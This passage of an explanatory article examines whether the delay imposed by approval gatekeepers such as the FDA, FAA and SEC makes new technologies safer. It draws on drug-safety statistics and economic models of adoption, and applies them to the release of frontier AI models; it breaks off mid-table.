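# Gatekeeper delay as a safety mechanism for new technologies

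## What is gatekeeper delay, and how could it make a technology safer?

Many new products need somebody's permission before they reach users. In the United States, a drug company needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a company that wants to sell shares to the public needs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to clear its registration statement. A body with this kind of power, public or private, is a gatekeeper. Gatekeeper delay is the time it takes a product to get that permission. It is about a year for an ordinary drug, several years for an airliner, and often months for a share offering.

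Researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed similar gates for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability at the time. Whether these gates would help depends partly on whether the delay itself prevents harm or the safety comes from what people do during it. The same question arose earlier with drugs, aircraft and shares.

### Two errors, one of them easy to see

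A gatekeeper can err by admitting something harmful, or by refusing or delaying something useful. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, the political scientists Carpenter and Ting (2007) call these Type I and Type II errors, after the terms in statistics. Their example of the first is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew worldwide in September 2004 after patients taking it in a trial had twice as many heart attacks and strokes as the control group. David Graham, an epidemiologist at the FDA, attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to the drug. Their example of the second is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. William Wardell, a physician, estimated that the delay of one beta-blocker caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find this figure plausible, but note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method and that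 they knew of no replication.

The second number is shakier because the deaths are harder to trace. People harmed by a drug on the market have prescriptions and medical records that mention it, but people who would have lived if they had had a drug die of the disease they already had, and nobody can identify them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, places them in "an invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, adds that the error of approving a harmful drug tends to correct itself, since the harm becomes visible and the drug is withdrawn. When nobody takes a drug, there is no similar evidence of the good it would have done.

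Officials respond to these incentives. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. A later Hoover Institution essay cites the view of Donald Kennedy, another former commissioner, that individual regulators are not wholly to blame for doing what the system rewards.

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models the incentive formally. The regulator in the model guards its reputation for protecting consumers and treats approval as hard to reverse. It therefore approves a drug only once the benefits outweigh both the apparent danger and the value of what it might still learn by waiting, which shrinks as evidence comes in. Organised patients, such as people with AIDS, push for earlier approval by making delay politically damaging. Carpenter also concedes that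 a regulator may not deserve its reputation, because drugs may have become safer through the companies' own improvements.

A long review is poor evidence that the regulator was careful, because a regulator that fears blame has a reason to delay even when it is learning nothing.

### Five kinds of elapsed time

The time between a finished product and its general use has five parts: testing, queueing, deliberation, waiting while others use the product, and staged exposure. What people learn varies greatly from one part to another.

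Testing produces evidence about the product itself. A drug goes through small trials for basic toxicity, usually in healthy people, and then larger ones for safety and effect in people with the disease. The Boeing 737 MAX 10, the largest version of Boeing's single-aisle jet, went through just under 1,000 test flights, totaling over 2,000 hours, and another 1,000 hours of ground tests, according to Haynes (2026) in *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that the main costs of this kind of regulation come from the required experiments, not from the agency's decision.

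Queueing produces no information, because a complete application is just waiting for somebody to have time to read it. The SEC had an unusually clear example in 2025, when a government shutdown forced staff to stop reviewing filings and more than 1,000 registration statements piled up. When the government reopened on November 13, companies were waiting about 70 days for the first round of comments. *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026), which reports from a conference where the staff spoke, put the wait back at about 30 days by March 2026. The staff learned nothing about the companies from the extra 40 days. Short staffing can have the same effect less visibly, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports more than 1,000 vacancies at that agency in November 2026. The length of a queue depends on the gatekeeper's workload and budget and has little to do with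 how dangerous the product is.

Deliberation is harder to classify, because reviewers reading a file make no new observations of the product, but they can find things in the evidence that the applicant missed or played down, and they can ask for more studies. In 2025 the FDA sent 19 letters declining to approve applications as they stood, covering 18 novel drugs. The benefit of further deliberation presumably falls quickly, since a third reading of the same trial data will reveal less than the first.

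A gatekeeper can also wait while people elsewhere use the product. The launch lag, which is the time between a product's first sale anywhere in the world and its sale in a given country, can yield evidence from far more people than any trial enrols. This works only if people in another country use the product first and someone records what happens to them. The FDA often cannot wait for others. Of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025, 32 had no earlier approval in another country, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). If no one is using or testing the product anywhere, the wait is idle delay and produces no evidence.

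The last part is staged exposure, in which the developer or gatekeeper opens access in steps and decides between steps whether to continue, change course or stop. Exposure is the amount of real use a product has had, measured in patients, flight hours, users or queries, and detecting rare harms takes a great deal of it. Staging also requires someone to study the early results while it is still possible to act on them. Drug regulation has a poor record on this. Moore and Furberg, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, counted 85 follow-up studies that companies had committed to for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, finds that the FDA's power over a company is greatest just before a drug enters the market and drops significantly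 afterwards.

### The question, stated exactly

Hardly anyone disputes that testing can prevent harm, but it is an open question whether a longer wait reduces later harm when the testing is the same. Suppose two equally risky drugs arrive with equally good trials, and the FDA approves one after eight months and the other after sixteen. If delay itself makes drugs safer, the second should have fewer withdrawals, warnings and injuries for the same amount of use.

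Raw approval times cannot show whether delay makes products safer, because difficult products take longer to review. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives a median time to approval for standard applications of about 12 months in most recent years, but an estimated 15 months for fiscal 2023. The agency attributes the increase partly to that year's mix, which had more drugs with entirely new active ingredients, many of them with three-month extensions. If those drugs turn out to cause more harm than others, the slow reviews will not be the reason. A drug released later has also had less time to hurt anyone, so a fair comparison has to divide harm by exposure.

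Delay might also make a technology safer even if nobody learns more about the product. Other people can use the time to prepare. A hospital can train its staff, and a software company can fix the flaws that a new hacking tool would exploit. This helps only if they know what is coming and do the work. Regulators can use the time to write rules. The FAA routinely does this by issuing "special conditions" for designs with novel features that its existing standards do not cover.

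The third way delay could improve safety is by deterring companies from submitting bad products, but theory suggests this effect is limited. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and pays for each experiment and for the application. The prospect of rejection deters companies from submitting the worst products, but not those just below the standard, which still seem worth a try. A slow review makes applying more expensive, so it could deter a few more. But Carpenter notes in an earlier paper that a delay to one product may cripple a start-up, while an established company can absorb it. Slow review may therefore deter companies with little money as readily as it deters bad products. A gatekeeper that required the same trials but decided overnight would presumably keep most of the deterrent effect.

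### Three American gatekeepers

The FDA decides which prescription drugs companies may market in the United States. A company tests the drug in people under the agency's oversight, then submits the results in an application, and reviewers either approve it or explain what is wrong. The median time from receipt to approval in fiscal year 2025 was an estimated 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 months for standard ones, including any time the company spent revising and resubmitting. Companies pay fees towards the reviews, and in return the agency commits to target dates, which it met for 44 of the 46 novel drugs of 2025. A new voucher programme aims to cut some reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the agency delays whenever it can, though the targets may be restraining its old incentive to delay. Harm shows up in reports of adverse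 events, new warnings on labels and withdrawals, but it is often unclear whether the drug was the cause, since the patients were usually already ill.

The FAA certifies aircraft designs and, separately, the factories that build them. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists seven phases, from a first briefing to approval of mass production, with flight tests in the fifth. Certification takes five to nine years for a new type of aircraft and three to five for a modified version of an existing type, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, a page last updated in 2020. The European regulator, EASA, sets a period of five years for a large aircraft, with possible extensions, according to its *Aircraft certification*. The 737 MAX 10 received its certificate on October 20, 2026, after a wait that Werner (2026) puts at five years in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.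 Harm is easier to count in aviation than in medicine, as crashes and deaths per flight or per flight hour, but crashes are so rare that it takes years to learn much from the record of a single aircraft type.

Review time runs from a complete application to the gatekeeper's decision, and it covers different work at the FDA and the FAA. A drug company applies after its main trials, so the FDA's twelve months are mostly queueing and deliberation. An aircraft maker applies near the start, so the FAA's years include the testing.

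SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know. They do no testing and do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. The company files a registration statement, the staff comment on it, and the company amends it. The company may not deliver the securities to buyers until the statement takes effect. Under the Securities Act of 1933, that happens automatically 20 days after filing, but The Wealth Advisor, a trade publication, says companies rarely use that provision in normal times. They ordinarily wait for the staff to finish, and the first comments alone take about 30 days. Harm is hardest to identify here, because investors lose money for many reasons that no reviewer could have caught. A fall in the share price therefore proves little without evidence of fraud or misleading accounts.

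### How AI models reach their users

Training an AI model is a very large computation that sets the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, on which the model's behaviour depends. The result is essentially a file, which the developer's staff can immediately use to write code or run experiments. This internal deployment can begin well before the public hears of the model.

A developer can give outside users access to a model in two main ways. It can keep the model's weights on its own servers and let people send queries over the internet. This service may be open to everyone or limited to selected organisations, which is called restricted release. Or the developer can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

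The two routes differ most in what a developer can do when something goes wrong. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor it, add safeguards, limit who uses it, or switch it off. The FDA can take a drug off the market and the FAA can ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them to thousands of private computers, so a staged release can't be reversed after that point.

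Carpenter and Ezell point to two further differences between AI models and drugs. Users can retrain a model or build other software around it, and either may change its risks after a reviewer has approved the original. An unreleased model is also dangerous if a thief copies its weights and uses them, while an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf endangers few people. They ask whether a gatekeeper for AI would have to grant permission earlier, before a large training run or for operating a large data centre. If a delay applies only to public release, the developer can still use the model internally and a thief can still steal the weights.

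## How much can be learned by waiting?

Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in 1 patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people will probably not produce a single case, and studying the results for another year won't produce one either. Evidence about rare harms grows as more people take the drug, so a gatekeeper can learn more about them from a month of heavy use than from years in which nobody takes it.

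### The arithmetic of rare harms

If each use of a technology independently has a chance p of causing a harm, the chance that n uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a drug that harms 1 in 10,000 patients, this is about 26% among 3,000 patients and 95% among 30,000. The formula depends on the number of uses, not on time, so if the harm follows quickly after use, 30,000 people who take the drug in one month give the same chance of at least one case as 30,000 who take it over five years.

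The same formula gives an upper limit on the risk when n people have used a product and none has suffered the harm. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, up to about 10,000 could still be injured.

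Most trials are smaller than that. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted the people who had received each new medicine before its approval, for medicines the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for those with "orphan" status, which are mostly for rare diseases. By the rule of three, a harm that no one in a group of that size experienced could still be as common as 1 in 600 for ordinary medicines and 1 in 110 for orphan medicines. The median across all medicines fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards.

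Even these limits overstate what trials can detect, because a single case usually looks like chance. Grabowski and Wang write in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that trials of several thousand people would normally miss a harm as rare as 1 in 1,000, although a trial that gave the drug to 3,000 people would very probably include a case. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) therefore warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* against using the absence of cases in a study to dismiss a safety concern.

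Before RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, was licensed in 1998, trials had found no link with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. Once the vaccine was in general use, it caused about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. By July 1999 infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses, and CDC, the US public health agency, recommended a pause after 15 reports of the condition. Its early comparisons were inconclusive. In one, CDC estimated that vaccination nearly doubled the risk, but the margin of error ran from half the risk to almost eight times the risk. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, after larger studies confirmed the link.

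The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each in more than 60,000 infants. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* describes this as enough to reveal a risk of intussusception as large as RotaShield's, and the trials found no such risk. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that later studies of general use in some countries found a smaller risk, of one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants. A harm ten times rarer takes about ten times the exposure to find, so some harms are too rare for any trial to detect.

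### Why a slow launch can beat a long wait

Exposing users to a product reveals its harms but also causes injuries, so the aim is to detect a harm after exposing as few users as possible. Suppose a product harms 1 user in 10,000 soon after first use. Each report takes 30 days to arrive, and the company withdraws the product as soon as it receives the third.

If 100,000 new people start using it every day, the third case occurs, on average, within the first eight hours, but nobody finds out for another 30 days. By then about three million people have used the product and about 303 have suffered the harm. If only 1,000 people start each day, the third case occurs around day 30 and is discovered around day 60, about twice as late as in the fast launch. But by then only about 60,000 people have used the product, and about 6 have suffered the harm.

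In general, the expected number of victims is k + prL, where k is the number of cases needed for an alarm, p is the chance that a user is harmed, r is the number of new users a day and L is the reporting time in days. No schedule can avoid the first k cases. The other victims start using the product while those cases are being reported. A staged release reduces their number by lowering r, and faster reporting does so by lowering L. With 100,000 new users a day, cutting the reporting time to 3 days reduces the total from 303 to 33.

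If the company waited idly for a year before the fast launch, it would learn nothing, and the same 303 people would suffer the harm a year later.

Three cases is a realistic threshold. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard statistical test that requires at least three reports and evidence that the reaction is unusually frequent among reports about that drug. Thirty days is an optimistic reporting time. American companies must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of hearing about it, but they may not hear for months. For the six drugs in the study, the median time from the reaction to the FDA's receipt of a report was about three to four months if the label already listed the reaction, and about six to eleven months if it did not. With a reporting time of 180 days, the fast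 launch in the example harms about 1,803 people and the slow one 21.

Hashiguchi and colleagues also found that exenatide, a diabetes drug, had been on sale for 33 to 44 months, depending on the statistical method, before reports of pancreatitis produced a signal. They calculated that the signal would have appeared within five months if every report had arrived 15 days after the reaction. Enough patients were taking the drug by then, but the reports had not reached the FDA.

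### Slow harms and common illnesses

The staging example assumes that the harm comes quickly and that people recognise it, but neither was true of the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib). Many people old enough to have arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame a painkiller. The only way to find the extra heart attacks is to compare the rate among people who take the drug with the rate in a similar group who do not.

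Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist, testified to the US Senate that 3,629 patients had received Vioxx before the FDA approved it, but only about 750 had taken either of its two lower doses for more than a year. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 1 of 412 on placebo. The rate was about three times as high on Vioxx, but that comparison rests on a single placebo case. The FDA's reviewer wrote that a larger database was needed to settle the question, but the agency approved the drug in May 1999.

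A larger trial was already under way. VIGOR had started in January 1999 and compared about 4,000 patients on Vioxx with about 4,000 on naproxen, an older painkiller. By December, patients on Vioxx had had 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.15 for those on naproxen. Psaty thought that the FDA might not have approved Vioxx without further studies if it had seen these results seven months earlier. This is a good argument for a seven-month delay in that case, because 8,000 people were in a trial at the time. Rereading the original file for seven months would have added no new cases.

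VIGOR still left room for argument because it had no placebo group. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the hearts of the patients who took it. Psaty considered this highly unlikely because a fivefold difference was far too large for such an effect. APPROVe, the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, compared the drug with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. The placebo group provided the baseline needed to tell whether patients on Vioxx were having too many cardiovascular events. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* gives the count as 45 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx against 25 of 1,299 on placebo.

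The two groups in APPROVe diverged only after 18 months. A million people who each take the drug for a month provide no evidence about a harm that slow. Time matters here because researchers have to follow the same patients for long enough to see the harm. An international guideline for long-term medicines asks for at least 100 patients with a year of use. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 patients has a case, the harm could still affect 3 in 100 during that year. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that minimum for only 73% of ordinary long-term medicines. No plausible extension of a review would cover the slowest harms. Among new American drugs that had safety problems after approval, the first such event came after a median of 4.2 years.

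### Who uses it first, and who keeps count

A clean safety record is evidence only about people like those who produced it. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for its rate. If only 150 of those patients are over 80, the limit for that age group is 1 in 50. VIGOR excluded patients who took aspirin or had recently had heart trouble, yet in one study that Psaty cites, 42% of people who used Vioxx in ordinary life had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Naproxen users in the community had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of those in VIGOR. A drug that doubled the risk would therefore add between one and two heart attacks a year per 1,000 people like the trial's patients, and nearly twelve per 1,000 people like the drug's eventual users. Staged release has the same weakness if the first users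 are unusually healthy, skilled or careful.

More than 80 million people took Vioxx, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Voluntary reporting still did not provide a timely warning. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected reactions and found that heart attacks on Vioxx crossed the usual threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. About 93% of the cases in the database occurred before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the danger was public.

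Evidence appeared in medical records much earlier, because doctors record heart attacks whether or not they suspect a drug. Patadia and colleagues found a signal in European records from the third quarter of 2000, but their method did not correct for other differences between patients, so some of the signal may have been bias. Moslemzadeh and colleagues reduced this problem by using British records to compare each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. The danger became detectable with this method two years after launch, and with a more conventional comparison of matched patients after three. Neither method found anything in the first year, so a short wait would not have revealed the danger even with good records.

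Weak reporting also changes the staging example. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, it takes about 50 cases to produce three reports. The fast launch harms about 350 people, only slightly more than before. The slow launch harms about 53 instead of 6, and the alarm comes after about 530 days instead of 60. Good reporting is even more important for a slow launch than for a fast one, because without it the small early stages will look safe even if the product is harmful.

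### Harms with no small cases

Staging accepts harm to a few people early on to spare many more later, which does not work if the first failure is itself the disaster. A program may run perfectly for years before a fault brings down every copy on the same day. Those years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the formula assumes that each use is an independent trial. Ten thousand copies of one program that meet the same untried situation are closer to a single trial.

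The rule of three is also impractical when even one event would be too many. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, testers have to observe three billion uses without one. They need to search actively for harms of this kind, and for rare behaviours in an AI model that ordinary use might not bring out. They can try to provoke the failure, or study near misses and faults in single components. This work also takes time, but a delay is useful only while testers are doing it.

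The following table matches kinds of harm with the delays that could reveal them.

| Kind of harm | Delay that could reveal it | What the delay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and quick, such as 1 user in 100 within weeks | Ordinary testing before approval | A few hundred users |
| Rare, quick and easy to recognise, such as 1 in 10,000 | A very large trial, a staged release, or a wait while people elsewhere use the product | Tens of thousands of users and fast reports |
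| Very rare, such as 1 in 100,000 | A wait during wide use elsewhere, or a long staged release | Hundreds of thousands of users and good records |
| Slow to appear | A trial or early stage that lasts longer than the harm takes to develop | The same users, followed throughout |
| Similar to a common illness | A trial with a comparison group, or a wait while researchers analyse medical records | A count of the same illness among similar non-users |
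| Concentrated in people whom trials leave out | A trial or early stage that deliberately includes them | Enough users from that group alone |
| Catastrophic, with no smaller cases first | Time for deliberate attempts to cause the failure | Knowledge of what might fail, and near misses to study |

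## When does economic theory favour delay?

Even an informative delay keeps useful products from people, and economists have modelled when the information is worth the wait. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how harm is discovered and whether people can stop using the product once it is.

### Option value

The basic argument for delay comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it would be worth undeveloped. Developers who wait can still build later, but they cannot restore the wilderness once they have built. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, because it keeps both choices open until people know more. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

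A gatekeeper can face the same problem. Suppose it can approve a product now or wait a year, and nobody can withdraw the product once it is approved. The product will be obsolete in two years. It has an 80% chance of being safe, with a net benefit of 10 a year, and a 20% chance of being harmful, with a net loss of 30 a year. Its expected value is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year.

Admitting the product now is worth 4 over the two years. Suppose the gatekeeper will know by the end of the first year whether the product is harmful. If it waits, it can admit the product only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it waits and learns nothing, it can only admit the product a year late with the same risk of harm, which is worth 2. The option value is the difference, 6. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the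 option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the gatekeeper in this example cares only about the average outcome.

The best choice changes if the gatekeeper can withdraw the product after a year, or if people can discover the harm only by using it.

| How the harm comes to light | Can the gatekeeper withdraw the product? | Value of admitting now | Value of waiting a year |
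|---|---|---|---|
| With time, whether or not anyone uses the product | No | 4 | 8 |
| With time, whether or not anyone uses the product | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| Only through use | No | 4 | 2 |
| Only through use | Yes | 10 | 2 |

Waiting is better only in the first case. If the chance of harm were 30% instead of 20%, the product would lose 2 a year on average, and waiting would also be better in the second case, by 7 to 5. Waiting can also provide information in the last two cases if people in another country are already using the product.

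### A regulator that learns during the review

Carpenter's 2004 model applies option value to a regulator guarding its reputation. The regulator revises its estimate of a drug's danger as trial results arrive. Its uncertainty after time t, measured as a variance, is 1/(1/s + t/σ²), where s is how much danger varies from drug to drug and σ² is the amount of noise in the results. Each year of data reduces the uncertainty by less than the year before. If s and σ² both equal 1 and t is in years, the uncertainty falls from 1 to 1/2 in the first year, to 1/3 in the second and to 1/4 in the third.

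The regulator approves the drug when its estimate of the danger falls to a set limit. This limit is strict at first, when there is a lot to learn, and loosens as uncertainty shrinks. Pressure from organised patients also loosens it, especially when they have no existing treatment, so the regulator accepts weaker evidence of safety and the expected review is shorter.

Companies that have submitted many drugs also get faster approvals, because the regulator knows more about them. In the model, even a company with a somewhat worse safety record than average can benefit in this way. Two equally dangerous drugs can therefore have very different review times, which makes it harder to infer from approval times whether delay prevents harm.

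Delay is valuable in this model because each day of review brings new trial data. At the FDA, the main trials usually come before the application, so much of this benefit disappears unless the agency asks for more studies. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that delays even when it expects no new information, because others will judge it in hindsight.

### When quiet years are reassuring

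The best-known economic argument for adopting AI slowly is a model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). In the model, an imaginary planner who counts everyone's benefits and losses decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the model represents as a single disaster at an unknown date. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and each of these suffers damage proportional to the technology's capability, since a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

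The planner does not know whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives at an average rate of λ per year. Each quiet day is slightly more likely if the technology is safe, so the planner gradually becomes more optimistic. If the initial probability of danger is p, then after t years without a disaster it is

pe^(−λt) / (pe^(−λt) + 1 − p).

Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause one disaster a year on average. After 60 days without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls only to about 46%, because even a dangerous technology would get through 60 days without a disaster about 85% of the time. After a year without a disaster, the probability is about 27%.

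Acemoglu and Lensman assume much slower learning in their own numerical example, which starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is. Six months without a disaster then reduce the probability of danger to 19.6%. An open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On these numbers, getting through those months without a disaster would have given almost no reassurance. The letter's better argument was that companies and outside experts could use the time to write safety protocols.

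A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the total cost of being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, the chance of one falls and the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one. Sectors switch in order of their potential for damage, from lowest to highest.

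Adoption speeds up later. Halving the probability of danger at least doubles the net damage the planner can tolerate in a sector, so once the probability is low, a further small drop lets many more sectors switch. If the old technology grows 2% a year and the new one 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The planner adopts the better technology more slowly because faster growth also makes a disaster more harmful. A year's delay gives up only one year's gain, while a disaster can trap a sector permanently. Suppose a trapped sector loses 1 unit in the first year and the loss grows with the technology. If the planner discounts the future at 4% a year, the total loss is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, at the lower growth rate and 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500, at the higher one.

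This result is fragile. The loss is as large as 500 because the growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the discount rate of 4%. At 3% growth, the loss would be 100. The result also requires the damage to exceed what the technology produces and to grow with the technology's capability. In an appendix to the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) instead treat the damage as a fixed amount, and under that assumption faster growth makes faster adoption optimal.

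Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the disaster is equally likely whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Delay leaves fewer sectors trapped when the disaster comes, but does not prevent it. The assumption also means that the planner learns as much in a year when nobody uses the technology as in a year when everybody does. They make this assumption for simplicity, and defend it on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in wide use. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk.

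If disasters come only from use, time without a disaster is much less informative. Suppose again that the initial probability of danger is 50%, and that full use of a dangerous technology would cause one disaster a year on average. At a tenth of full use, a year without a disaster reduces the probability only to 47.5%, and if nobody uses the technology, it stays at 50%.

### When harm comes to light only through use

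Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

The model has two periods, like the earlier example. In the first, the planner chooses what share of the possible uses of AI to allow. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the period equals that share. Suppose the planner starts with a 20% probability that AI is harmful. That probability falls to about 11% if the planner allows half of the uses and no harm appears, but stays at 20% if the planner allows none.

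Gans finds that a planner who can reverse adoption should allow either full adoption or none. With the earlier benefit of 10 and loss of 30, full adoption is better as long as the probability of harm is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, the planner expects a loss in the first year but accepts it to learn whether AI is harmful. If it is, the planner stops it, and if not, everyone benefits in the second year.

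If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to weigh what it can learn from early use against the risk of being unable to undo a harmful adoption. Learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a somewhat pessimistic one more willing to adopt. With a 20% probability of harm, the expected value is positive, so a planner with nothing to learn would allow full adoption at once. One that can learn by doing should start with about two-thirds of the uses and allow the rest if no harm appears. At 28%, the expected value is negative, and a planner with nothing to learn would allow no use at all, while one that can learn should start with about 43% of the uses.

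Gans then replaces learning by doing with lab learning and keeps the rest of the model the same. The planner no longer has any reason to allow use for the sake of information. If adoption is reversible, learning has no effect on how much use the planner allows in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The dispute is therefore mostly about the factual question of how much people can learn about a technology before they use it widely.

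The answer probably depends on the type of harm. Gans thinks lab learning works when a product behaves much the same inside and outside the laboratory, and gives drugs and building materials as examples. It works less well when harm depends on how people respond. A laboratory test may show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but it will not show whether students then learn less or find new ways to learn.

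Gans's conclusion also depends on how much use it takes to discover a harm. In the model, a tenth of full use gives a one-in-ten chance of discovering it. But if a harm affects users independently, far less than full use can be enough. If a product has three million potential users and harms 1 in 10,000, a first stage with a tenth of them will probably include about 30 cases, which may be enough to find the problem even if some go unreported.

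A small first stage can therefore be far better than a full launch. In the irreversible example with a 20% probability of harm, if giving access to a tenth of users is enough to reveal whether the technology is harmful, the small stage is worth 7.6, compared with 4 for a full launch and about 4.7 for starting with two-thirds under Gans's assumption. That is almost as much as the 8 from waiting in the original example, where the truth emerged without any use. In a commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

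Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar policy. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or should start in a sandbox, a limited trial under supervision. It then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that a tax on expected harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

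Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, study the best choice for a single planner, so neither model shows what happens when a rival developer releases a similar system during the delay.

### Adding withdrawal and liability

A gatekeeper may be able to withdraw a product after approving it, and courts may make the company pay for harm the product causes. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models approval, withdrawal and liability together. In the model, the company pays for tests before launch, and evidence continues to arrive after launch, possibly at a different speed.

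The ideal policy sets three thresholds for confidence that the product is good. If confidence falls to the lowest, the company stops testing and abandons the product. If confidence rises to the highest, the product goes on sale and stays on sale unless confidence drops to the middle threshold. The standard for staying on the market is lower than the standard for entering it, partly because a product in use continues to produce evidence.

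Left alone, the company in this model would launch immediately and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Making it pay for all the harm of a bad product would solve this if it also captured the full benefit of a good one. But some products, such as vaccines, also benefit people who do not buy them. With such products, full liability would lead the company to give up too early on promising ones, because it would bear all of the losses and receive only part of the gains.

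If these wider benefits are small, the regulator should apply the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal, and liability should discourage the company from testing too many poor products in the hope of a lucky result. If they are large, Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should remove liability and relax both standards to encourage more testing. They apply this to Covid-19 vaccines, favouring earlier approval and continued learning during use.

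Some evidence suggests that liability discourages innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of liability. However, in another paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. But the threat of liability is too weak to replace approval when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or could escape being sued.

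The option to withdraw approval later can replace some of the delay before approval, but only if withdrawal works. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) consider activities, mainly company mergers, that reveal their effects only once they are under way and are costly to undo. In some circumstances, a regulator does better by promising not to reopen its decision. The gatekeeper has to do more of its learning about an open-weight AI model before release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

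### The conditions behind each result

| Result | Conditions it needs | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
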